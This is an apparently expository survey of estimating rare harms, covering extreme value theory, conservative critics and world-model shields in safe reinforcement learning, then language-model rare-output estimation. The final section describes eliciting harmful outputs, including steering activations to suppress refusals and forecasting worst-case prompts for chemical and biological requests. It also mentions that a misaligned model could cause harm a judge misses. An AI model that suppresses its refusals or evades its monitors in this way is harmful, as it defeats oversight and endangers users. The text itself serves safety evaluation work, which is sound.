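Suppose the robot has made 10,000 trips with 50 slips and no falls, and the log records how far it tilted each time. Every slip tilted it more than 10 degrees, the average tilt in a slip was 15 degrees, and it falls over at 30. The observed frequency of falls is zero. A Pareto tail with $\xi=0$, which is an exponential curve, gives an estimate of about 0.9 falls in 10,000 trips, close to the true rate of 1.

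The same average excess also fits other shapes. With $\xi=0.2$ the estimate is 1.6 in 10,000, and with $\xi=-0.2$ it is 0.2 in 10,000, an eightfold range. Fifty slips determine $\xi$ only to within about 0.14 either way, which is too imprecise to distinguish these cases reliably. The fit also assumes that whatever causes small tilts causes large ones. If the parcel starts to slide at 25 degrees and pulls the robot over, the recorded tilts contain no evidence of this.

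The method needs costs that vary in size. If the log records only 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, it shows no near misses to extrapolate from.

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) fits such a tail to a critic's distribution of values. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) uses one to estimate the CVaR of an episode's total cost. In simulations that included hedging financial options, this method could outperform averaging the worst observed outcomes, which did quite poorly when there were few of them. So far the method works only for policies with few parameters, which rules out neural networks.

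*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents EVO, a method for larger policies. EVO collects episodes whose total cost is above the current average, fits a Pareto tail to the excess, and uses the tail to keep a high quantile of the cost under the limit. It also replays the most extreme samples more often. On several simulated tasks, EVO significantly reduced violations during training and kept rewards competitive. In plots of recorded costs, the Pareto tail fitted better than the normal curve that WCSAC assumes.

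Two of EVO's choices go beyond what the theory supports. The first is using an average as the threshold, when the Pareto result holds for high thresholds. The second concerns samples from earlier policies, which Gao and colleagues add because they acknowledge that a few extreme values can dominate the fit. To correct for the change of policy, they multiply each stored cost by the importance weight. The weight should change how much a sample counts, but here it changes the size of the cost, so an old cost of 10 with a weight of 2 enters the fit as a cost of 20. A high quantile would not protect the robot anyway, because 99.99 per cent of its trips involve no fall and even the 99.9th percentile of the cost is therefore zero.

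### Whether caution makes agents useless

A common objection to conservative critics is that an agent that predicts danger everywhere will do nothing. Another applies to the many algorithms in which the policy learns from the slope of the critic's estimate, meaning how the predicted cost changes as the action changes. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that a conservative critic inflates costs over such wide areas that this slope becomes weak or misleading.

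Inflation causes this when it varies in ways unrelated to the danger, or when estimates reach a ceiling. Adding 0.3 to every estimate leaves all the slopes unchanged. In the creeping example, the conservative term added about 0.06 per step on average. If every step got the same addition and there were no cap, the estimates of a critic with $\gamma=0.99$ would eventually rise by 5.6. With a cap of 1, two actions with true risks of 0.01 and 0.02 would both show as 1, and the estimates couldn't steer the policy toward the safer one.

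Bethell and colleagues' remedy, the Uncertain Safety Critic, inflates cost estimates most where they are uncertain. It scores each training example by how sensitive the critic's parameters are to it, so unusual examples score high. The logarithm of one plus the score becomes the weight of the conservative term, and the weight doubles if the predicted cost is above average. After each update, the method also pulls the estimates for the most uncertain examples toward the costs of their nearest low-uncertainty neighbours.

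The method was tested on six simulated tasks and compared with a plain safety critic and a conservative one modelled on that of Bharadhwaj and colleagues. In one task, CarButton2, a car must press the right button among 14 obstacles, with a cost limit of 5. The results for this task show the conflict between safety and usefulness.

| Critic | Cost in training | Reward in training | Cost after training | Runs that succeeded after training |
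|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 7.5 | 31.3 | 100% |
| Plain | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Conservative | 6.5 | 6.5 | 14.1 | 80% |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 6.3 | 7.7 | 13.6 | 100% |

The agent with the plain critic had no violations after training because it never completed the task. Uselessness is therefore a real problem, but deliberate overestimation did not cause it here, since the agent with the conservative critic succeeded far more often.

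The evidence on slopes is stronger. On a map of one task, CarGoal2, the squared error in the predicted slope was 0.58 for the plain critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for the new one, which is 83 per cent lower than the plain critic's. The conservative critic separated dangerous areas from safe ones slightly better than the others, even though its slope error was the largest.

Bethell and colleagues also report about 40 per cent fewer violations. In a conference version, also called *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) specify that this figure compares their agent with one that had no safety mechanism, on a single task, CarButton1. On that task, the conservative critic had a slightly lower cost than theirs (5.6 against 6.0) but earned less reward. In ten runs after training, the new method's average cost exceeded the limit in four of the six tasks, and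 was roughly three to four times the limit in three of those.

Minimising the published formula would lower the estimated cost of randomly chosen actions. Bethell and colleagues describe raising that estimate, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues did, so the formula may contain a misprint.

Averaging over neighbours could also be harmful when violations are rare, because it uses the costs recorded at single time steps, and almost every time step near a rare accident has a cost of zero. A slipping robot has a true cost value of 0.02, but its neighbours are other slips that had not yet ended in a fall, so averaging would pull the estimate toward zero. In these experiments, each contact between the car and an obstacle had a cost of 0.2, and contacts were frequent enough for neighbours to be informative.

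### Reading an inflated estimate

A filter can work well with an inflated estimate. If the true risk is certain to be no higher than the estimate, any action with an estimate below the limit is acceptable. Some proposals for overseeing AI systems would use cautious bounds on harm in this way. But few of the methods that deliberately overestimate cost provide that certainty. Although the margin in CAL resembles a confidence limit, Wu and colleagues chose $k$ by how well the agent performed, and the result is not guaranteed to exceed any particular share of the true values.

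The estimate is also not a probability. An output of 0.3 from a conservative critic could mean that 30 per cent of such episodes fail, or that the policy's behaviour has recently changed. An operator who used it to decide how many robots to insure, or whether a handrail was worth its price, would repeat the mistake in Smith's screening-test calculation, where a deliberately cautious input made the answer worse.

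Correcting the outputs afterwards is harder than it was for rebalanced training data, where one formula applied to every output and preserved their order. Deliberate overestimation inflates outputs by different amounts in different states and can reverse their order, as it did for creeping and driving. The operator could group states by output and count how often visits to each group end in a violation. But if the true rate in a group is 1 in 1,000, measuring it to within 10 per cent takes about 100,000 independent visits, and the result would apply only to that version of the critic and policy.

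It is easier to keep the estimate and the safety margin separate from the start than to separate them later. CAL stores its critics' ordinary estimates and adds the margin only when it updates the policy, so an operator can read both numbers. The conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues includes the inflation in the training target for every earlier step, so nobody can subtract it afterwards.

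## Imagining violations in a learned model

Conservative critics inflate their estimates to make up for missing experience. A program can instead generate artificial experience. It trains a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then runs imagined episodes in it. Researchers often call such a model a world model, especially when its inputs are camera images.

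### How imagined episodes produce an estimate

The model trains on ordinary transitions from a log or replay buffer. The program then picks a starting state, the policy chooses an action, and the model predicts the next state and its cost. Repeating this for $H$ steps gives one rollout. The average over $m$ rollouts from the same state and action is an estimate of the cost value:

$$\hat Q_C(s,a)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\hat c_t^{(i)}+\gamma^H\,\hat V_C\big(\hat s_H^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

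Here $\hat c_t^{(i)}$ is the predicted cost at step $t$ of rollout $i$, and $\hat V_C$ is a critic's estimate for the state where the rollout stops. If every rollout runs to the end of its episode, the last term disappears and the program counts imagined violations. Most systems use short rollouts and keep the critic, which they also train on the imagined steps.

At 200 steps per trip, the delivery robot's log of 50,000 trips contains 10 million transitions. Only five of them include a violation, but all of them show how the robot moves, so the model has much more to learn from than the five violations alone. Imagined falls also cause no damage, so the operator can start thousands of rollouts just after a loss of grip, as in the staged trials, without needing a harness.

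The benefit depends on what the model predicts. If it only counts frequencies, a million rollouts from a loss of grip would return the log's estimate of 0.02, with the same relative error. A model that predicts the robot's tilt from its speed, braking and load can do better, because it also learns from ordinary turns and from slips without a fall. Its rollouts can combine a fast approach with late braking, even if the two never occur together in the log.

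### Specifying the harm in advance

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, assume that an engineer can specify which states are violations. Their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, can therefore recognise harm without examples of it. It only needs a model that correctly predicts when the agent will reach those states.

A driver has to look ahead only as far as the car's stopping distance. Thomas and colleagues generalise this by assuming that once a violation has become unavoidable, it happens within $H^*$ steps. During training, an agent that reaches a violation stays there and receives a reward of $-C$ on every later step. Every safe action is worth more than every unsafe one if

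$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards per step. With rewards from 0 to 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $H^*=10$, any $C$ above about 0.106 is enough, because the agent pays it forever.

The proof assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state. When results are random, the penalty has less effect because it is weighted by the probability of a violation. With these numbers, a fall would lower the delivery robot's total reward by at most about 111, including penalties, so a 1 in 10,000 risk of falling would lower its expected total by about 0.011, a hundredth of the maximum reward for one step. An appendix outlines an extension to random outcomes, but Thomas and colleagues did not test it.

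The algorithm trains an ensemble of neural networks as its dynamics model. It starts ten-step rollouts from states in the replay buffer and uses a randomly chosen network to predict each step. These imagined steps make up 90 per cent of the critic's training data. On four simulated walking and running robots, the algorithm earned reward similar to or higher than that of several methods without a dynamics model, including Recovery RL, with a fraction of the violations.

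### Learning the cost from images

LAMBDA, the algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022), learns both the dynamics and the cost from camera images. It samples five plausible versions of its world model, runs 15-step rollouts in each, and uses the highest of the five cost estimates. It also uses the highest reward estimate, which encourages the agent to explore.

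In six simulated navigation tasks with a limit of 25 units of cost per episode, LAMBDA finished training with average costs between 9 and 23. It was the only method tested that met the limit in every task, and it used one or two million steps of real interaction, while the others used ten million or more. But LAMBDA often broke the limit during training, when its costs averaged about 0.036 per step, or 36 per 1,000-step episode. When it used the average of the five models instead of the highest estimate, its policies were less safe and earned less reward.

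SafeDreamer (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) achieved much lower costs. One version plans before every action. It imagines 500 sequences of 15 actions, refines them over six rounds, and looks for the highest reward among those with an acceptable predicted cost. If too few are acceptable, it favours those with the lowest predicted cost. Another version trains a policy on imagined rollouts, so it can act without planning.

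On five camera-based navigation tasks, the second version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3 per cent fewer violations. In a car-racing game where skidding counted as a violation, it averaged 0.04 violations per episode, compared with 580 for the same kind of world model without safety training, and its reward was less than 2 per cent lower.

"Nearly zero" cost is still far from a limit of one fall in 10,000 trips. Huang and colleagues set SafeDreamer's limit at 2 units per episode in the camera tasks because prediction errors gave even completely safe states a small predicted cost. With a limit of zero, the planner might have rejected every action. They also measured final performance over ten episodes at a time, and a delivery robot that fell once in 10,000 trips would complete ten trips without a fall 99.9 per cent of the time.

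### Checking an action before taking it

World models can also filter the actions of an existing policy. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, the agent simulates 512 futures of 15 steps before each move. A critic's estimate at the end of each future extends the look-ahead to 30 steps, or two seconds of play. If fewer than 99 per cent of the futures look safe, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations takes over.

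In a single training run of 40 million frames per game, this reduced violations from 11,726 to 8,579 in *Assault* and from 15,697 to 4,889 in *Seaquest*. The best score rose in *Assault* and fell in *Seaquest*. The guarantee covers the error from sampling a limited number of futures, but only if those futures follow the game's true dynamics.

This filter would miss the delivery robot's risk. On the wet patch, a fall has a probability of 0.001, so 512 accurate futures would contain about half a fall on average, and the filter allows up to five unsafe futures. The critic wouldn't help much, because a future counts as unsafe only if its predicted cost reaches about 97 per cent of the cost of a certain violation. If a rollout ended just after a loss of grip, a correct critic estimate of 0.02 would leave it in the safe group. The filter also uses the lower of two critics' estimates to prevent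 overestimation, which makes it even harder for a future to count as unsafe.

More recent work applies world models to a wider range of tasks. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) uses a fixed dataset to train a driving policy on imagined rollouts with safety estimates. *AnySafe* (2025) trains a safety filter in a world model and lets the user provide an image at runtime to specify what the robot should avoid. *SafeDojo* (2026) extends the approach to vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. Other recent papers study how world models fail, and their results matter more for rare harms.

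### When the log contains no fall

Suppose the robot's log covers only 10,000 trips, with 50 losses of grip. There is a 36 per cent chance that none of them ended in a fall. In that case, a model that counts frequencies would assign zero probability to a fall after a loss of grip, and no number of rollouts would produce one.

Large numbers of rollouts can also create false confidence. If the operator ran a million imagined slips without a fall and applied the rule of three, the upper limit on the risk would be 3 in a million, when the true risk is 2 per cent. The 50 real slips only support a limit of about 6 per cent.

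A neural network may give a small probability instead of zero, but that number can depend entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. Suppose the network predicts the robot's greatest tilt during a slip as a normal distribution, with a mean of 15 degrees and a standard deviation of 5 degrees taken from the recorded slips. The probability of passing 30 degrees, where the robot falls over, is then about 0.0013, which is 15 times too low. An exponential tail with the same mean, like the one fitted earlier, gives 0.018.

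The model's cost predictor also has few violations to learn from. Unsafe examples became a smaller share of LAMBDA's data as the agent improved, so As and colleagues gave them more weight in training. Like rebalanced replay, this weighting raises the predicted probabilities and adds no new violations. Huang and colleagues report that sparse costs also made SafeDreamer's cost critic hard to train.

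Some harms are hard to predict because the sensors miss the cause. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) distinguishes two such cases. In an estimation gap, the model can't detect whether a violation is happening, as when a cooking robot must estimate a pan's temperature from an ordinary camera image. In a prediction gap, the violation is obvious once it happens but impossible to foresee, as when the robot tips a bottle and its sensors can't show whether the bottle is full. An unmeasured parcel weight could cause a prediction gap for the delivery robot, however many trips it records.

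### Errors that grow with the rollout

Each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so errors accumulate. Researchers call this compounding model error. If each imagined step has a 1 per cent chance of putting the robot somewhere it could not really be, about 14 per cent of 15-step rollouts and 87 per cent of complete 200-step trips contain such an error.

These errors can also make the model predict harm that wouldn't happen. If it wrongly predicts a fall on one step in 100,000, it predicts an average of 0.002 false falls per 200-step trip, 20 times the true rate. A model accurate enough for a limit of 25 units of cost can therefore be useless for a limit of one fall in 10,000 trips.

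Training a policy in the model rewards it for exploiting the model's mistakes, so it can learn to steer toward states that the model wrongly treats as safe. A planner has a similar problem, because the bias from picking the lowest estimate grows with the number of candidates. If 500 candidates all had the same true cost and independent errors, the lowest estimate would be about three standard deviations too low, twice the bias for the robot's ten reactions.

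In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated control tasks and examined where its errors occurred. Its predictions often looked convincing but were wrong, mostly in situations the training data rarely covered. In one kind of error, the model redrew an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data, before it had predicted any movement. A similar error could make a model show a wet floor as dry.

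Hansen and Wang developed three warning signals that need no labels, including one that measures how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise. Each had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with rollout quality. When they used one of these signals to choose what data to collect, 50 new episodes per task raised average performance on ten unfamiliar tasks from 0.28 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Data from expert policies or human players raised it to 0.36.

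The results support their view that poor coverage causes most of these errors, at least in simulation. The remedy is to collect data where the model is weakest, but for rare harms that may mean approaching or causing the accident.

Ordinary tests can miss these errors as well. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, argue that average prediction error on typical inputs hides catastrophic failures under rare combinations of conditions and actions. Their search method found failures that conventional tests had missed and that recurred on the same or similar inputs.

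### Models that agree and are wrong

Disagreement within an ensemble of models can fall even as a rollout becomes less accurate. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model that LAMBDA and SafeDreamer use. They started 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar states in four simulated control tasks. The rollouts tended to drift back toward familiar states, where the ensemble agreed, even though the real system would have gone elsewhere. A model that worked directly with joint positions and speeds instead became visibly unstable, and its ensemble disagreed strongly.

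For the delivery robot, an imagined slip could turn into ordinary driving after a few steps without the ensemble raising an alarm. Berger and colleagues describe the drift as an observation, not a definitive finding, because part of the evidence comes from inspecting plots.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested a case like the wet patch. They trained a world model on 1,500 simulated car trips with no slippery ground, then added a zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as usual. Ensemble disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside. A filter that relied on this disagreement reacted too late, and the car hit an obstacle.

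Their own filter compares each predicted state with the state inferred from the next camera image. Recent errors set a radius $q$ around the next prediction $\hat z$, up to a fixed maximum, and the filter uses the worst safety value inside that radius:

$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert\le q}V(z)$$

A low $V$ means danger. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error jumped, the radius grew, and the filter steered away in time. Cao and Bansal also ran 480 tests on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images were out of date, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter.

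The ensemble filter wasn't always worse. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a vase, it had the fewest failures when Cao and Bansal disturbed the model's predictions, though it often stalled the arm.

The method's guarantee allows exceptions that could easily include a rare harm. With the settings for the vase task, the error may exceed the radius on up to about 30 per cent of time steps in a long episode, and even this bound holds with only 95 per cent probability. The filter also reacts to errors only after they happen. If the model's data contain no slips, the start of a slip would trigger the filter. But if the model predicts slips well and has no data on falls, the first large error could be the fall itself.

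### What each remedy needs to know in advance

Short rollouts limit compounding error, but they only work if harm follows soon after the starting state. In Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, the engineer must choose a rollout length without knowing $H^*$. Rollouts of 15 steps from the depot would never reach stairs 200 steps away, so the program also needs starting states near the danger, or a critic that is already accurate there. Even a perfect model doesn't remove this limit. Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used the true simulator but had no cost critic, and it struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles because its planning horizon was too short.

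An ensemble needs at least one member that predicts the harm. A member can do this without a recorded fall if the designer includes falling as a possible outcome. Suppose a model starts with a uniform prior on the probability of a fall after a loss of grip. After 50 safe slips, its average estimate is 0.019. The highest of five sampled estimates averages about 0.044, which is cautious compared with the true probability of 0.02, and this caution comes entirely from the prior.

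Worst-case rollouts need a set of predictions that is certain to contain the true next state. Under that assumption, Thomas and colleagues proved that their method chooses a safe action whenever at least one action has a high enough worst-case value. But their practical algorithm uses the average prediction, because the worst case harmed exploration and was probably too cautious. For the delivery robot, a set that includes every possible outcome would include a fall on every wet patch, so creeping and driving at normal speed would look equally bad. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves safety throughout learning, provided that the model's uncertainty is well calibrated and the dynamics and constraints meet regularity conditions.

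Built-in physics can supply information about violations that the log lacks. An engineer who knows the robot's weight, its centre of gravity and the friction of wet floors can calculate when it will tip over, even if it never has. Specifying only the cost function also helps. In tasks where SafeDreamer received positions and distances instead of images, it calculated the cost directly from its predicted observations, and Huang and colleagues could set the cost limit to zero. LAMBDA's designers suggest that such built-in knowledge might let an agent learn to respect its limits from imagined violations alone.

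The physics has to include the mechanism that causes the harm. Equations that treat the parcel as fixed, for example, will miss the falls that a sliding parcel causes. The engineer also has to know how often each floor condition occurs, just as they would with an adjustable simulator. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that the value of future world models will depend more on recognising the futures that matter than on generating more of them. Someone has to think of the sliding parcel before the model can include it.

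## Estimating rare harmful outputs of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score, or logit, for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. In the terms used for the delivery robot, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, the policy is the language model, and a violation is a harmful output. The cost value is then the probability that a partly written response will turn out harmful, which Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) call the prefix value function in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

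Some parts of the problem are easier than in robotics. The next state is the old text with one more token, and the model gives that token's exact probability, so an evaluator can calculate the importance weight of any response. An evaluator with access to the model's parameters can also read its activations, the internal numbers it uses to compute the logits. Queries take few resources, and a harmful answer in a test hurts nobody. The main unknown is how often users will send each prompt.

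Scale makes the problem harder. Liu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, an output with a probability of one in a million would appear about 2,500 times a day.

### Searching for prompts or extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark with known answers. The task was to estimate how often a random prompt makes the model output a single target token, which stood in for a harm. The model always output the token with the highest logit, so only the prompt was random. Prompts were 21 to 34 tokens long and came from eight distributions, including Python code, English words and Spanish text, with each token drawn independently.

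They used three small models with one, two and four layers. They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) prompts from each distribution to establish the true frequencies, then chose up to 256 targets per distribution with frequencies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use about 65,000 prompts. With that many, plain sampling would find the most common targets 0.66 times on average and the rarest 0.00007 times.

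Two of the methods used importance sampling over prompts. One raised the probability of tokens that tended to increase the target's logit, treating each position in the prompt separately. The other took a random walk, changing one token at a time and favouring prompts with a high target logit, so it could find tokens that only had an effect together. The random walk did worse than the first method on the one-layer model but better on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens.

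The other two methods fit a distribution to the model's activations or logits on ordinary prompts and extrapolate into its tail, so they don't need to find any prompt that produces the target. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the activations just before the final calculation for $n$ prompts and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many of those would make the model output the target. If both parts contribute equally to the target, estimating the probability of an event that occurs with probability $p$ takes about $1/\sqrt p$ prompts instead of $1/p$. For a probability of one in 100 million, that is 10,000 prompts instead of 100 million.

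QLD treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. With a much larger budget, its accuracy levelled off and was still worse than that of importance sampling, so the independence assumption limited its accuracy.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate $\hat p$ against the true probability $p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on their ratio:

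$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

| Method | Average loss, one layer | Average loss, four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to logits | 2.36 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.48 |

Even the best of these results is rough. A method that underestimated every target by a factor of 3.8, or overestimated every target by a factor of 11, would also have a loss of 1.48. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An evaluator wouldn't have those probabilities in practice.

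They remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a prompt that triggers the output. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so that finding an input for a chosen output is infeasible. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate if one treats the function's outputs as random.

### Splitting a rare output into levels

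Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested another approach on the same benchmark. Splitting turns a rare event into a chain of likelier ones. It needs a score $s$ that measures how close a case is to the event, and a series of rising thresholds $L_1,\dots,L_K$, the last of which is the event itself:

$$P(s\ge L_K)=P(s\ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}P(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

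For the delivery robot, $s$ could be its tilt angle. A simulator would continue only the runs that tilted past 10 degrees, then only those that passed 15, and so on up to 30. This resembles the staged trials, except that the program reaches each stage by itself.

In Parulekar and Liu's method, $s$ is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the model outputs the target when $s$ is above zero. The program starts with 2,000 sets of activations from ordinary prompts. It sets the first threshold on $s$ so that about 40 per cent of them pass, discards the rest, and copies those that passed until there are 2,000 again. It then tries 900 small random changes to each copy, rejecting any that would take it below the threshold, before setting the next threshold. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds.

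The random changes have to follow some distribution of plausible activations. Parulekar and Liu use a heavy-tailed curve, scaled to match activations from 65,536 prompts. The result is therefore the target's probability under that curve, which may include activations that no prompt produces. The choice of tail matters as much as it did for the robot's tilt. In a check on prompts made of random hexadecimal characters, a normal curve gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of 12 targets, compared with 1 of 12 for the heavy-tailed curve.

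### Scoring underestimates and overestimates

A developer who underestimates a harm may release a dangerous model, while one who overestimates it may waste effort on false alarms. The relative cost of these mistakes depends on the harm, so Parulekar and Liu propose a loss with an adjustable balance:

$$\int_p^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\epsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The integral adds up the distance from the true value $p$ over the range from $p$ to $\hat p$. The denominator penalizes underestimates more heavily, and a higher $\alpha$ increases that penalty. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The average over all targets weights each loss by $p^{\alpha-2}$, so a tenfold error counts about the same at 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in a billion.

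With $\alpha=2$ and $\epsilon=0$, this is the Itakura–Saito loss, which charges 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. With $\alpha=1.5$, both cost about 3. The choice changes which method wins on the four-layer model:

| Method | Average loss, $\alpha=1.5$ | Average loss, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 707 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 380 | 279,000 |
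| QLD | 47 | 857 |
| Splitting | 28 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison but worst in this one. It often found no prompt that produced the target, so it returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's adjustment replaced those zeros with a small positive number, whereas the new loss penalises them by an amount that depends heavily on $\epsilon$. With the $\epsilon$ used for $\alpha=1.5$, the penalty for a zero is about 30 if the true probability is 1 in a billion and about 3,400 if it is 1 in 100,000. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the published code for QLD, which improved its results.

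QLD beats splitting at $\alpha=2$ because it tends to overestimate, which is penalized only lightly at that setting, while splitting sometimes severely underestimates. Splitting's lead at $\alpha=1.5$ is less secure than it looks in the table. A one-in-a-billion target appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so the estimate used as its true probability has a relative error of 48 per cent. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per target.

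A proper scoring rule can penalise underestimates more heavily without rewarding forecasters who inflate every estimate, because a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting the probability they expect. Suppose an evaluator thinks that a harm's probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. The average is about 5 in a million, or 5,000 expected harms in a billion queries. The integral above has its lowest expected value at that average, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Squared error on a logarithmic scale, another common measure, is not proper. Its expected value is lowest at 1 in 10 million, which would predict only 100 harms in the same billion queries.

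The weight $p^{\alpha-2}$ can undo this guarantee because it depends on the unknown probability. At $\alpha=2$ the weight is always 1, so it has no effect. At $\alpha=1.5$ it is 100 times as large for the one-in-a-billion case as for the other, and the best answer is again 1 in 10 million. Parulekar and Liu show that the weighted loss is lowest when every estimate equals the truth, but their result doesn't cover an evaluator who is unsure of the truth.

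### Forecasting the worst prompt

Developers may also want to know about the most dangerous prompt that users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this from a small evaluation set. For each prompt they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. In most of their tests the behaviour was a specific harmful sentence. They can compute the chance of that sentence directly from the model's token probabilities, even if the model has never produced it.

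Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-\kappa}$$

and fits $C$ and $\kappa$ to the ten highest values in the evaluation set. Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −13.8 and −9.2, so making $n$ ten times larger divides the logarithm by 1.5. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is then about 0.002, and for the worst of 100,000 about 0.017.

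This formula corresponds to a Gumbel tail, one of the three shapes that extreme value theory allows for the largest of many independent draws. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with how a language model's training error falls as computing power grows, so the main support for it is how well its forecasts work.

They tested it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, with 100,000 generated prompts requesting information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some of the misses must have been very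 large. The method underestimated the worst case in 34 per cent of forecasts, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler curve fitted to all the prompts.

The tail assumption fails if a different kind of prompt appears beyond the range of the sample. Suppose 1 prompt in 20,000 uses an unusual format that reliably produces the harmful answer. An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts would miss that format 95 per cent of the time, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts would contain five on average. The method also assumes that evaluation prompts and real ones come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt. They tested deployments with at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the evaluation set, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

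### Harms that need a judge

A program can easily recognise a particular token or sentence, but a dangerous answer can take many forms. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) therefore used another language model to judge whole responses. They put 313 harmful questions to five models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most predictable answer to each question, 1.6 per cent of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each question, 74 per cent of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

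Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities from fewer responses by sampling from an unsafe version of each model and applying importance weights. They made the unsafe version by changing the model's activations in a direction that reduces refusals. In their tests, this method generally matched plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The unsafe version can also generate only the opening of a response, with the original model generating the rest. This keeps the weights of long responses from varying too much, because the original model's tokens all have a weight of 1.

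Both estimates relied on the same judge, so their agreement doesn't show that either measured real harm. If one response in a million is harmful, and the judge recognises every harmful response but also flags 1 harmless response in 10,000, the measured rate is about 101 in a million, and almost all of it is false alarms. Estimating a one-in-a-million harm therefore requires a judge with a false-alarm rate well below one in a million, and a rate that low is also hard to measure because false alarms are then so rare. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm that the judge fails to detect.

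The definition of harm may also change after a test. Liu and colleagues use a form of splitting that still works well when this happens. Their program pauses a batch of responses at intervals and groups them, first by their activations and later by a harm score. It copies responses in the rarer groups and drops some from the more common ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. All the text comes from the original model, so the weighted responses remain valid for a new definition. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, most versions of their method gave estimates within about 2 per cent of the reference value. Two methods that had concentrated on the original definition gave estimates about 60 per cent too low.

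The gain in efficiency was small, however. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. With 14,336 samples, the typical error of a single run was still about 160 per cent. Grouping responses by harm score alone did worse than plain sampling, because the first few words of a story rarely show how it will end.

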